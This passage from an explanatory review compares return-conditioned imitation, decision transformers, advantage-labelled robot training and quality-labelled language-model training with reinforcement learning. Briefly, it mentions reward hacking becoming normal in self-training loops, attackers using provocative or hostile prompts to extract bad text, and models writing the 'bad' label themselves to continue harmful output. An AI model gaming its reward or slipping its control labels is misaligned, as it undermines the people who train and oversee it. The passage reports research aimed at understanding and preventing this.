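Return-conditioned imitation has trouble here because it labels each move with the points that the walker who made it went on to earn. Every move from the start is labeled 0. A request for 1 point from the start matches no example, so the training data doesn't determine the network's response. A request for 0 points sends the model to the junction half the time, and from there to the dead end.

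Dynamic programming, the technique behind CQL and IQL, values a move by the best that could follow it:

Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s, s′ is the situation it leads to, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The calculation works backwards from the end:

1. Turning towards the prize at the junction earns 1 point, so that move is worth 1.
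2. Going from the start to the junction earns nothing immediately but leads to a move worth 1, so it is worth 1 as well.
3. Going to the pond is worth 0, so the best first move is towards the junction.

It doesn't matter that the two good moves came from different walkers, because the calculation handles each move separately.

A developer could try to fix the return-conditioned model by requesting 0 at the start and 1 at the junction. A model that reads only the current situation would then turn towards the prize, but it would still reach the junction only half the time. A decision transformer also reads its earlier steps, and no run in the data that came from the start turned towards the prize.

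Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether neural networks could overcome this by generalising. In the easier of two simulated mazes, all the recorded walks from the start moved in a useful direction. A small network that read only the current situation did almost as well as dynamic programming, while the decision transformer failed completely. The small network also failed when the team added walks that led from the start in a useless direction. It had apparently succeeded in the easier maze by copying the usual first moves, which happened to be good.

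### Mistaking actions for evidence

A different error arises when demonstrators knew something the model cannot observe. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens it. The model is trained on recordings that show only which box the expert opened and that it held the prize.

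The model can predict the expert's results perfectly because the expert always opens the box that holds the prize. But when the model chooses, it picks a box at random, because the expert used each box equally often. It then treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, and predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, although the correct probability is still 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

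The error can grow over many steps. The team imagined five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that each pay out 25% of the time. An expert knows which machine is best but plays it only 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10% of the time. A model imitates the expert without information about which machine is best, so each machine starts with a 20% probability of being the best.

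Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that machine 3 is the best should fall to about 8%. If the model treats its own choice as a hint from the expert, the probability rises to 33% instead, so a loss makes it more likely to play machine 3 again. In one of the team's 20-round runs, the model played a poor machine 19 times. When the calculation ignored the model's choices and used only their results, the model tried several machines and moved towards the best one.

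Ortega and colleagues point out that requesting a return can cause the same error. In a driving simulation by Villaflor and colleagues, a top score depended partly on whether the car in front was about to brake. A model asked for a top score acts as if that car will speed up, although the request contains no information about the other driver.

Language models have this problem too, because they treat text they have written the same way as text written by people. Ortega and colleagues' paper opens with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food chatbot keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer has said that the menu is tacos.

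They propose fixing this by letting the model act during training and having the expert show, at each step, what the expert would have done. The model then learns to predict the expert's action from a history that contains its own actions. Recordings can't teach this, because they don't show what the expert would do after the model departs from the recorded action. The team describes learning from recordings alone as an open problem, but expects little harm where observations quickly reveal whatever the expert knew.

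### Removing luck from the label

Several fixes keep the basic method but change what the developer asks for. *You Can't Count on Luck* proves that, with unlimited data, a model reliably delivers a requested outcome only if that outcome is independent of luck, meaning that learning the outcome doesn't help predict what the environment does next once the past situations and actions are known. A return of 10 in the opening example fails this test because it reveals that the gamble succeeded.

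The paper's remedy, ESPER, has three stages:

1. One network sorts episodes into groups, while a second network uses the group labels to help predict the next situation. Training adjusts the groups so that the labels stop helping, while still indicating which actions the agent took.
2. The program calculates the average return of each group.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned model learns from the data, with each episode's own return replaced by its group's average.

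In the opening example, the program would ideally put all the gambles in one group and label each of them 0.1, including the 50 that paid 10. The safe episodes would keep their label of 1, so asking for the highest available label would lead to the safe action.

ESPER scored the maximum of 1 in the three-action game and won about 81% of its games of 2048, compared with CQL's 70%. In Connect Four, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, ESPER averaged 0.99 and CQL 0.61 against an opponent that sometimes made random omissions. The comparison with ordinary return conditioning in Connect Four is unclear because the paper gives that method's best average as 0.8 in one place and no more than 0.2 in another. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its results can vary with how the first stage happens to group the episodes.

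Yang and colleagues took a similar approach in *Dichotomy of Control*. Their program learns a label z that summarises the rest of an episode, subject to two constraints:

MI(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. The label can therefore carry information about the agent's later actions, but not about luck in its rewards rₜ or next situations sₜ₊₁. A second network learns to predict the average return for each label. In use, the program samples many labels and gives the policy the one with the highest predicted average.

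Yang and colleagues tested this on a case where a good action is rarely chosen and a bad one is common. Ordinary return conditioning chose the two actions equally often, as did cloning only the successes. Their method performed about as well as possible at every setting they tried. They also tested it on FrozenLake, a game in which the player slips at random on ice. It performed similarly to the decision transformer when the training data was fairly good. With very poor data, it still played reasonably well, while the decision transformer was hardly better than plain cloning. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not solve stitching.

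Villaflor and colleagues instead trained separate models of the driver and of the surrounding traffic. Their planner considers up to 16 ways of driving and 16 ways the traffic might respond, then chooses the way of driving with the best worst case. In the straight-road test it never crashed and scored 78.5, almost the same as the best controller in the data.

All three repairs learn to predict returns, so they at least partly reintroduce value functions. ESPER and *Dichotomy of Control* do this by averaging the returns of complete episodes, which lets them correct for luck. They cannot stitch because they do not use dynamic programming.

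### Asking for the best return from here

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses stitching by dropping the requirement that the target be consistent. At each step, the program sets the target to the highest return that any recorded episode earned from the current situation. In the maze, the target would be 1 point at the junction even though it had been 0 at the start. A separate network estimates this return from the data.

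This saves the developer from guessing a target. On the nine running-robot datasets, a small return-conditioned network averaged between 55 and 58 with three fixed rules for setting the target. Liu and colleagues' version averaged 67. The decision transformer improved less, from 75 to 76.

One step of the maze remains unsolved, because the highest return recorded from the start is still 0. Liu and colleagues therefore propose relabelling the data repeatedly. Each pass raises a move's label if the data contain a higher return from the resulting situation than the return that followed in that episode. After one pass, the move from the start to the junction gets a label of 1. They prove that in a deterministic task, enough passes produce the best policy that can be built from the demonstrators' actions. They distinguish this procedure from dynamic programming, but the two are closely related,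 since both pass the value of good later moves back to earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues' simpler version still left much of the stitching undone. In the medium-sized benchmark mazes for a four-legged robot, it scored between 1 and 4, while the decision transformer scored 0. When they added a critic trained by dynamic programming, the score on one of these mazes rose to about 50.

The repair also doesn't account for luck. In the opening example, the highest recorded return is 10, so the program would request 10 and the model would gamble. Liu and colleagues describe failure in random environments as a fundamental limitation of return conditioning and an open theoretical problem.

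### Adding a critic

Most of the highest-scoring repairs use a critic. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compares several of them. An early variant, QDT, uses a critic to relabel the returns in the data. Later ones, including QT and QCS, train the transformer both to imitate the recorded actions and to choose actions that the critic rates highly.

Yang and Zhang noticed that these later variants often pursue high returns regardless of the request. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, is meant to make the model's behavior depend on the request again. Training randomly raises or lowers the requested return, and penalizes the model if a higher request leads to an action that the critic rates lower, or a lower request to one it rates higher. The critic trains alongside the model and learns from the actions the model would take if asked for a higher return.

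The table averages their results for the nine running-robot datasets and the two medium-sized mazes. The last column gives the typical gap between requested and achieved scores on the running robots, so lower is better.

| Method | Running robots | Medium mazes | Gap from request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 76 | 3 | 21 |
| IQL (no request) | 77 | 71 | – |
| QT | 90 | 70 | 34 |
| QCS | 90 | 81 | 33 |
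| Q-ALIGN DT | 95 | 81 | 9 |

Adding a critic lets decision transformers solve mazes that the original could not. However, the scores of QT and QCS followed the requested return less closely than the original's did. Q-ALIGN DT improved both performance and how closely scores followed the request. After training on ordinary running data, it could also run at specified speeds when the researchers changed only the requested return, although it was less accurate than the best method trained for that task with expert examples.

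Q-ALIGN DT relies heavily on its value function. Yang and Zhang proved that, under simplifying assumptions, requesting an extremely high return makes the model choose the action with the highest estimated value. The request then has the same effect as ordinary value maximisation, so the quality of the policy depends on the accuracy of the value function.

These scores come from benchmarks with almost no randomness, so they are evidence about stitching and control but not about gambling. A critic should also help with gambles, because it learns the average return of each action. An accurate critic would rate the gamble in the opening example at 0.1 and the safe action at 1.

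## Can a return-conditioned model outperform its best training examples?

A model asked for a high return usually outperforms the average of its training data when returns reflect good choices rather than luck. Outperforming the best example is harder because the data contain no examples of performance that good. Researchers have tried asking for a return above any on record, cancelling out the mistakes of individual demonstrators, and letting the model practise and learn from its own results.

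### Asking for more than anyone achieved

A return is a number, so a developer can request one higher than any in the data. The result depends on how the network generalises. If higher returns went with faster running in the training data, an even higher return might produce even faster running. But the network might instead respond to every very high return by imitating the best runner it has seen.

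Chen and colleagues varied the requested return widely on Atari games and simulated robots. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly on Pong and two of the robots. In Seaquest, they could request more than the best recorded episode had earned, which they took as a sign that the model is "sometimes capable of extrapolation". But the model scored only 2.5 there, on a scale where a professional human scores 100, so it was improving on weak play.

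More often, performance levels off as the requested return increases. In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) tested a model trained on recordings of mediocre performance in the one-legged hopper task. The model's returns rose with the requested return up to a point and then stayed flat, even when the request was far outside the range of the data. After the model was also trained on its own attempts at the task, exceptionally large requests lowered its returns slightly and made them more variable.

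Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, let the model help choose the request. They trained one model on 41 Atari games, using about four billion steps recorded while DQN agents were learning to play. At each step, the model predicts how likely each return-to-go is, given the game so far. The program then favours the high ones:

chance of requesting R ∝ P(R) × exp(κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

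P(R) is the model's prediction, R_low and R_high are the ends of the scale (−20 and 100), and κ sets how heavily the program weights high returns. Lee and colleagues used κ = 10.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to a return of 20, 39.9% to a return of 50, and 0.1% to a return of 90. After the reweighting, the program requests 20 about 10% of the time, 50 about 84%, and 90 about 6%. It therefore usually requests a good return to which the model assigns a substantial probability. It never requests a return with a predicted probability of zero.

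With human play again set at 100, the training data averaged 101 and the model averaged 126. (Both averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.) The model also beat a model of the same design that simply imitated the data in 31 of the 41 games. These results are good evidence that the return-conditioned model plays better than its typical training example.

To test whether the model could beat its best training example, Lee and colleagues compared its top three runs in each game with the highest score in the training data. They found significant improvements in a number of games. Comparing top runs with a record score is fair, but it shows only that the model sometimes beats the record, not that it does so in a typical run. The team also trained the model only once, so the results don't show how much its scores would vary if it were trained again.

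The model may have set the records because it is asked for strong play at every step, while even the best recorded episode contains some weak stretches. Requests for unprecedented returns probably don't explain the records, because the program is built to request plausible returns. A smaller version of the model did better when trained on all the data than when trained on only the best 10% of episodes, and it also beat a plain imitator trained on that best 10%.

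An average of 126 is above human level, but the model was imitating programs rather than people, as with the earlier Breakout score. Models trained on a single game outperformed it.

Chess looks like a good place to test whether a model can surpass the people it imitates, because records of online games include the players' ratings. A developer could train a model to predict moves from the position and the player's rating, then request moves at a rating above any in the data. If the data stop at 2000, the model might respond to a request for 2500 by extending the trend it found between 1000 and 2000. That seems feasible where improving means blundering less often, but much harder where stronger players use ideas that weaker ones never try.

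The Maia chess programs, which Zhang and colleagues used as opponents to calibrate their ratings, are instead trained on games filtered by player rating, so each imitates people in a narrow band, such as 1100 to 1200. This kind of filter can select the strongest players available, but not a player stronger than all of them.

### Cancelling individual mistakes

Zhang and colleagues' own chess models never received a rating. The models limited to players rated under 1000 and under 1300 exceeded those limits because the team lowered the temperature, which in its usual form changes each move's probability p as follows:

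new probability ∝ p^(1/τ)

At a temperature τ of 1, nothing changes. As τ falls towards 0, the most probable move takes over.

If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% split evenly among four different mistakes, an exact imitator finds the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 64%, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to more than 99.9%. A lower temperature favors the most common move, which is the best one here because the players who err don't all make the same mistake.

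If the 60% had all made the same mistake, that mistake would win the vote, and the low-temperature model would make it almost every time. The mistakes must therefore be diverse, but they can all come from one person. Zhang and colleagues prove that a vote can improve on a single expert who sometimes answers at random, because that expert's random errors rarely coincide. They prove the same for a group of experts who each know a different subject and guess on the others.

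The team used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each move. For the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance from 37.8% to 39.95%. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%. Most positions changed little, but in a few the gain exceeded 5 percentage points, which fits the idea that the vote helps mainly by preventing occasional blunders.

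Zhang and colleagues investigated why the model limited to 1500 showed no such gain by measuring how widely players' moves varied in positions that occurred at least 100 times. The moves varied most in the data limited to 1000 and least in the data limited to 1500. The team suggests that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with random mistakes added, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in this way. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on three datasets and on a measure that leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

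Two of the three models therefore beat the best player in their data, though not the best humans. In principle, a vote among grandmasters could choose better moves than any one of them, but the failure at 1500 suggests that the gains shrink as players' errors become less random. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

A developer can also combine voting with a request for a high return, but this helps only if the request makes the good action the most common one, as the earlier example with actions A and B showed.

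### Practising and relabelling

Zheng and colleagues noticed a similar effect in robots. Their model generally earned more when it took the average of its predicted actions than when it sampled at random. But random sampling was more useful while the model was practising, because it produced more varied attempts. Their method, the online decision transformer, learns from those attempts:

1. After ordinary training on recorded data, the program fills a store with the best recorded episodes.
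2. The model plays one full episode. The program requests twice the return of an expert.
3. The program adds the new episode to the store, removes the oldest one, and labels the new one with the return the model really earned.
4. The model trains on the store for 300 updates, then plays again.

The training also discourages the model from becoming too predictable, so that it keeps trying different actions. Zheng and colleagues tried raising the request gradually, much as upside-down reinforcement learning does, but a fixed request worked better. Without the relabelling, performance soon stalled at a poor level.

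The table gives scores before and after 200,000 steps of practice. An expert program scores 100 on the running-robot tasks, and the maze scores are percentages of successful attempts. The last column gives scores for IQL, the value-based method described earlier, after the same practice.

| Robot and data | Before practice | After practice | IQL after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 67.0 | 97.5 | 66.8 |
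| Hopper, medium-replay | 86.6 | 88.9 | 96.2 |
| Walker, medium | 72.2 | 76.8 | 80.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 68.9 | 76.9 | 70.6 |
| Cheetah, medium | 42.7 | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| Cheetah, medium-replay | 40.0 | 40.4 | 44.1 |
| Four-legged robot, medium | 91.3 | 90.8 | 100.9 |
| Four-legged robot, medium-replay | 86.6 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| Four-legged robot in a small maze | 53.1 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| The same maze, more diverse data | 50.2 | 56.0 | 56.8 |

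Practice helped a great deal on two tasks and hardly at all on the cheetah task. IQL started with higher scores on most tasks but gained much less, so the two methods ended with similar scores. The hopper result is impressive because the program that generated its medium data was only about a third as good as an expert. However, Zheng and colleagues compare the model with its own earlier performance, so their scores can't show whether it beat the best recorded episode.

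Practice also made the hopper's return less responsive to the request. Before practice, the return followed the request over most of the range, but afterwards almost any request above a low threshold produced the same return. The model had apparently settled on one way of hopping, which left the developer with little control over its score.

Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, found that the online decision transformer still struggles when its original data have low returns. They attribute this to asking the model for returns far above what it can currently earn. They improved its performance by adding updates from TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a critic.

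*Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) drops the relabelling, which made the supervised method work but interferes with reinforcement learning. Algorithms such as PPO compare the probability of an action under the new policy with its probability when the model took it. If relabelling has changed the request in the meantime, this comparison is wrong and training becomes unstable.

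### When practice makes the policy worse

Relabelling treats whatever happened as what the model was trying to do, which can make a good policy worse in a random environment. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with an example that has one step and two actions.

Suppose a machine has a left and a right button. Pressing a button sends a ball to that side 60% of the time and to the other side 40% of the time. Half of the commands ask for the ball on the left and half on the right. The best policy is to press the button that matches the command, which succeeds 60% of the time.

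Start with this policy and run it 100 times:

- In the 50 runs with the command "left", the agent presses left. The ball goes left 30 times and right 20 times.
- In the 50 runs with the command "right", the agent presses right. The ball goes right 30 times and left 20 times.

The ball has now gone left in 50 runs, and the program labels them all "left". The agent pressed left in 30 of them and right in 20, so the retrained model presses left only 60% of the time when commanded to send the ball left. Its success rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40%, or 52%. Another round gives the same proportions, so more practice or data doesn't bring the success rate back to 60%.

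Štrupl and colleagues prove that this happens in a wide class of random environments. It happens whenever, with one step left, two commands require different actions and every action has some chance of satisfying either command. The earlier success-only example, in which the probability of B rose to 90%, avoids the problem because it has only one goal and the program discards failures instead of relabelling them as successes at something else.

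The harm is small when luck plays a small part. If each button worked 99% of the time, the retrained policy would succeed 98% of the time. A follow-up paper, *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), proves that repeated upside-down training converges to optimal policies in deterministic environments. In environments that are close enough to deterministic, the resulting policies are close to optimal if one of two extra conditions holds. One concerns where episodes can begin, and the other requires the deterministic version to have a single best policy.

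The 2025 paper removes these extra conditions by mixing a fixed share of random actions into each new policy. This version closely resembles the online decision transformer, whose convergence Zheng and colleagues had left as an open question. Because the random actions remain, they limit how good the policy can become. In a deterministic environment with four possible actions, one of them best, and a 10% random share, the chance of choosing the best action approaches 92.5%. A smaller random share would raise this limit, but the guarantee would then hold only in environments that are closer to deterministic.

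All of these results assume a finite environment, unlimited data and a policy that fits the data perfectly. They explain why practice worked on the nearly deterministic robot benchmarks, but they are less useful for predicting what a large neural network will do in a kitchen.

### Labelling a robot's own attempts

Physical robots face plenty of luck, since cloth bunches up and cardboard sticks together. The robotics company Physical Intelligence therefore labels actions by how much they helped instead of by the return that followed. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe the system. It controls two robot arms using camera images and a written instruction, such as a request for an espresso. Before it practises, the model learns from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many robots. The practice has four steps:

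1. The robot attempts the task, and each attempt gets a label for success or failure. A human operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with failure counting as a very long delay.
3. The program uses these predictions to judge each action. Suppose the network expects 200 more steps, and 50 steps later it expects 120 more. The robot has saved 30 steps compared with the prediction, so its advantage is 30.
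4. If the advantage is above a threshold set for that task, the action gets the text label "Advantage: positive". Otherwise it gets "Advantage: negative". The model then learns to predict all of the recorded actions from their labels.

In use, the model always receives the positive label. The program also labels every human correction positive, on the assumption that the operators correct well. After each round of practice, the team retrains from the original pretrained model instead of the latest one, which they found helps prevent policy drift. One round was often enough for a large improvement.

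The full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on folding varied laundry and making espresso. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. In the team's comparisons, labelling significantly outperformed a version of PPO that used the same robot data. Amin and colleagues say they want robots to exceed the speed and reliability of human operators, but they measure these gains against other versions of the robot policy, so the gains are not evidence that the robot beats its best demonstration.

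The method can also strengthen the effect of the "positive" label by comparing the model's probabilities with and without it and exaggerating the difference. In the earlier example with actions A and B, the label "success" raised the probability of B from 10% to 25%, which tripled its odds. Tripling the odds again would raise the probability to 50% without any new data. Amin and colleagues mostly avoid strong settings because these can push a robot towards extreme, aggressive movements. They prefer to raise the threshold for a positive label.

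In *ALIGN*, a successor from another group, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that subtracting two predicted scores and applying a threshold turns small errors into wrong labels. Their labelling network takes two moments from an episode and directly classifies whether the robot has made progress. It is trained on ordinary demonstrations to predict whether the second moment comes more than 30 video frames after the first. Wang and colleagues also feed the label into every layer of the network that produces the movements, because a label in the text prompt may have little effect by the time it reaches that network.

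The researchers trained robots on 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 that included many failed attempts and recoveries. In 30 trials per task, ALIGN stacked bowls successfully 90% of the time and hung up keys 57% of the time. The best competing method that used advantage labels succeeded 57% of the time with bowls and 33% with keys. Most of the improvement in key hanging probably came from how the label entered the network, since ALIGN's labels were only slightly more accurate than those from a method like Amin and colleagues' (89.9 against 88.5 on a combined measure of precision and recall).

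ALIGN makes better use of a mixed dataset, but it learns only from human demonstrations and not from its own attempts, so it gets no new information about what works. The tests don't compare its success rate with that of the people who recorded the data.

### Is practice still an alternative to reinforcement learning?

Practice adds information to the data, while requesting a higher return or lowering the temperature does not. When a robot tries a new grip and drops the cup, it records an outcome that may be missing from every demonstration. Srivastava and colleagues trained agents that began with random play and ended by solving a spacecraft-landing game. With enough practice, nothing about the method limits it to the level of its first examples, or to human level.

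The drawback is that the "best training example" keeps changing, because each good attempt joins the data. Whether this still avoids reinforcement learning depends on which part of reinforcement learning the developer wanted to avoid. The network's updates remain supervised, so they are simpler to run on large models and can use old data. But the system acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Amin and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning, which seems accurate.

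The supervised update is little reassurance to someone who wanted imitation because human behaviour is safer to copy. Marks warned that reward hacking could come to look normal, and this applies to any loop that adds the model's own successes to its training data.

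## Does labelling text by quality work as well as reinforcement learning for language models?

Amin and colleagues trained robots on actions labelled "positive" or "negative" and then always supplied the positive label. Researchers had already tried the same recipe on text:

1. A program scores each passage, for example with a classifier that estimates how likely the passage is to offend readers.
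2. The program puts the label "good" in front of passages that score above a threshold, and "bad" in front of the rest.
3. The model trains on all of the passages by ordinary next-word prediction.
4. In use, the program puts "good" in front of whatever the model is about to write.

Luck and stitching cause less trouble when a language model writes a single reply than they do in games and mazes. Each word the model picks leads to exactly one new situation, the old text plus that word. There is also nothing to stitch, because no two routes lead to the same partial reply. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, therefore expected labels to do about as well in dialogue as methods that train a critic. Luck matters more over a whole conversation, because the other person's replies can't be predicted with certainty.

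### Why keep the bad examples?

Deleting bad passages is simpler than labelling them, but it also removes any useful information they contain. Suppose a forum post correctly explains how to bleed a radiator but insults the person who asked. Filtering out the post removes the explanation too, whereas a model trained on the post with a "bad" label can learn the explanation and associate the insults with the label.

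How much labelling helps depends on what the model would otherwise miss. Sodhi and colleagues fine-tuned small language models to suggest replies to customer-service agents. A suggestion counted as a success if it scored high enough on an automatic measure of how close its meaning was to the human agent's reply. With a fifth of the data, labelling beat filtering, which means training on only the best replies, by an average of 1.4 percentage points over three datasets. With four-fifths of the data, the average lead was 0.4 points, and filtering did better on one dataset. A pass through the data took 1.24 hours with labelling and 0.48 hours with filtering, so the lead might vanish at equal computing time.

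In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used labels from the start of training. Each model had 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and trained on 3.3 billion tokens of web text or Python code. The team labelled each sentence or line separately, which worked much better than labelling whole documents. They trained separate models to avoid offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and breaches of Python's style guide. Every method used the same number of training tokens, so the models trained on filtered text went through it more than once.

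A classifier gave text from a model with ordinary training an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for a model trained on labelled text. Filtering beat labels on code style and did at least as well on a test of whether code worked, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did. The measure of general ability was how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, then a leading model.

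Labels also worked best when the team used them throughout training. The score for personal information was lowest, at 0.0013, with labels from the beginning, compared with 0.0018 when the team added them for the second half of training and 0.0023 for only the last tenth. But an attacker who searched for provocative prompts could still get the model to produce more bad text with every round.

Because the labels are part of the text, a model can also write the "bad" label itself halfway through a reply and continue with bad text. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes preventing this by setting the probability of writing that label to zero.

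This experiment is good evidence that labelling works better than deletion, but it provides little evidence about how labelling compares with reinforcement learning. It also tested two offline methods that give high-scoring passages more weight, and both barely improved on ordinary training. Korbak and colleagues tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the model's own output too, but left out the results because they couldn't get it to compete with supervised fine-tuning.

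### Early comparisons with reinforcement learning

Several teams published direct comparisons of labelling and reinforcement learning in 2022 and 2023. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on labelled samples of its own writing. The model writes continuations of many prompts, and a program sorts them by score into five equal groups and labels each group. The model trains on all five groups, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. It then writes new continuations given the top label, and the cycle repeats.

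Lu and colleagues used this method, which they called Quark, to make GPT-2 less toxic. They drew 25 continuations of each prompt and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. It was 52% for the original model, 4.4% after PPO and 3.5% after Quark, which also trained faster. Human raters noticed less of a difference. On prompts like those used in training, they picked Quark's text and PPO's as the less toxic equally often. The human result deserves more weight because the automatic scores came from the same toxicity classifier that had supplied the reward.

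*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) describes a method in which each training passage contains a question, then "Bad:" and a weak answer, then "Good:" and a better one, so the model can learn what separates them. Users then prompt the trained model for the good answer. Human raters preferred its summaries to those of a PPO-trained model in 45% of comparisons, preferred the PPO model's in 31%, and rated the rest as ties. Simple one-word labels did slightly worse than PPO on automatic measures of summary quality. The smallest models did slightly worse with the paired format than with ordinary fine-tuning.

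In Sodhi and colleagues' customer-service tests, labelling beat PPO on all three datasets. On the retail dataset, the success rate was 27.6% before training, 31.4% after training with labels, and 27.4% after PPO. PPO therefore did not improve the success rate there, and its reward fluctuated during training.

SteerLM, another method from 2023, replaces "good" and "bad" with several ratings. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, one model learns from human ratings to score answers on attributes such as helpfulness, then labels a larger dataset with these scores. The language model trains on the labelled answers, and a user can then request, for example, 4 out of 4 for helpfulness. The original training does not check whether the model's answers match the requested ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a revised version that samples several answers and trains the model towards those that fit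 the request. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own simplified version of SteerLM came to produce much less natural text, though that paper proposes a rival method.

These comparisons show that labelling was a serious competitor to PPO as small research groups could run it at the time. They are not evidence that labelling beats well-run reinforcement learning, because in each case the team that proposed or favoured labelling also set up PPO, the models were far weaker than today's, and nobody gave the two methods the same total compute.

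### Written feedback as the label

A one-word label omits most of what a reviewer might write. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, used the whole review as the label. Their seven-billion-parameter model answered mainly mathematics questions, and GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, reviewed each answer in a sentence or so, such as "correct and clear, though slightly verbose". They then trained their model to produce each answer given the question and the review.

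When the trained model is used, the prompt includes a favourable review of the answer it is about to write. The model had clearly learned to match the quality of its answers to the review. On one set of maths problems, it got 68.5% right with a fully positive review and 17.1% with a fully negative one, compared with 63.8% before training.

Luo and colleagues then train the model on its own answers. The model writes an answer when given a positive review, GPT-5-nano writes a new review of that answer, and the model trains on the answer paired with the new review. The table compares this method with filtered imitation, which trains only on correct answers, and with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. Scores are average percentages correct.

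| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Filtered imitation | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Review labels | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Filtered imitation, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Review labels, then practice | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Labelling did slightly worse than filtering on a fixed set of answers. In mathematics, both scored at least about 8 points below GRPO. Training the labelled model on fresh attempts added 10 points and brought it level with GRPO, just as repeated rounds closed the gap in the example with actions A and B. This suggests that learning from fresh attempts matters more than whether the update uses a label or a reward.

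The result is best read as a tie. GRPO received scores from the same grader, which makes the comparison fairer than the early ones. But Luo and colleagues don't report equal computing budgets, and the labelled model had an extra stage of training first. Changing details of the labelled method, such as the batch size or the style of the reviews, moved its maths average between 32.8 and 38.7, a range about twenty times as wide as its lead over GRPO. A laboratory would normally reward maths answers by checking them against the known solution, which is more reliable than using GPT-5-nano's scores and could benefit both methods.

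Asking for praise can have unintended effects. When some of the requested reviews praised concise answers, the model wrote shorter ones, was accurately praised for their brevity, and trained on that praise, which made its answers shorter still. The team had to remove every review that mentioned length. A survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that models trained on criticism may also learn to follow it even when it is mistaken.

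### Labels for where text comes from

Labels can also describe a text's source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts source information, such as a web address, before each training document. This improved results on several tasks, even when the prompt contained no address. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that, in experiments with artificial languages, models trained with source labels did better on long prompts but not on short ones. On short prompts they were worse at identifying the kind of text, presumably because they had less practice doing so when the labels usually provided that information.

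A label can also lose its hold when the surrounding text points the other way. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why with a model that has read Wikipedia and Reddit and has to guess which one it is continuing:

p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | text, source) × p(source | text)

The model's prediction is a weighted average of its predictions for the two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. If the text so far has a 90% chance of being from Wikipedia, the Wikipedia prediction gets 90% of the weight and the Reddit prediction gets 10%. A few chatty sentences can reverse those weights, so whoever writes the text controls the model's style. If the source is supplied directly, the model doesn't have to infer it from the text.

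Castillo and colleagues therefore send the labels through a separate network that the text cannot influence. Instead of "good" and "bad", they use 844 labels for features of the upcoming text. Their three-billion-parameter model kept following its labels under hostile prompts that defeated ordinary prompting in comparable open models. This addresses the weakness that Korbak and colleagues found under attack. The result concerns control, though, and the team didn't test whether labels can teach a model to solve harder problems, where reinforcement learning has been most successful.

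### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting reverses this method. The developer describes a *bad* behaviour in the training prompt and leaves the description out when the model is used. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally picks up both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English, often still in capitals.

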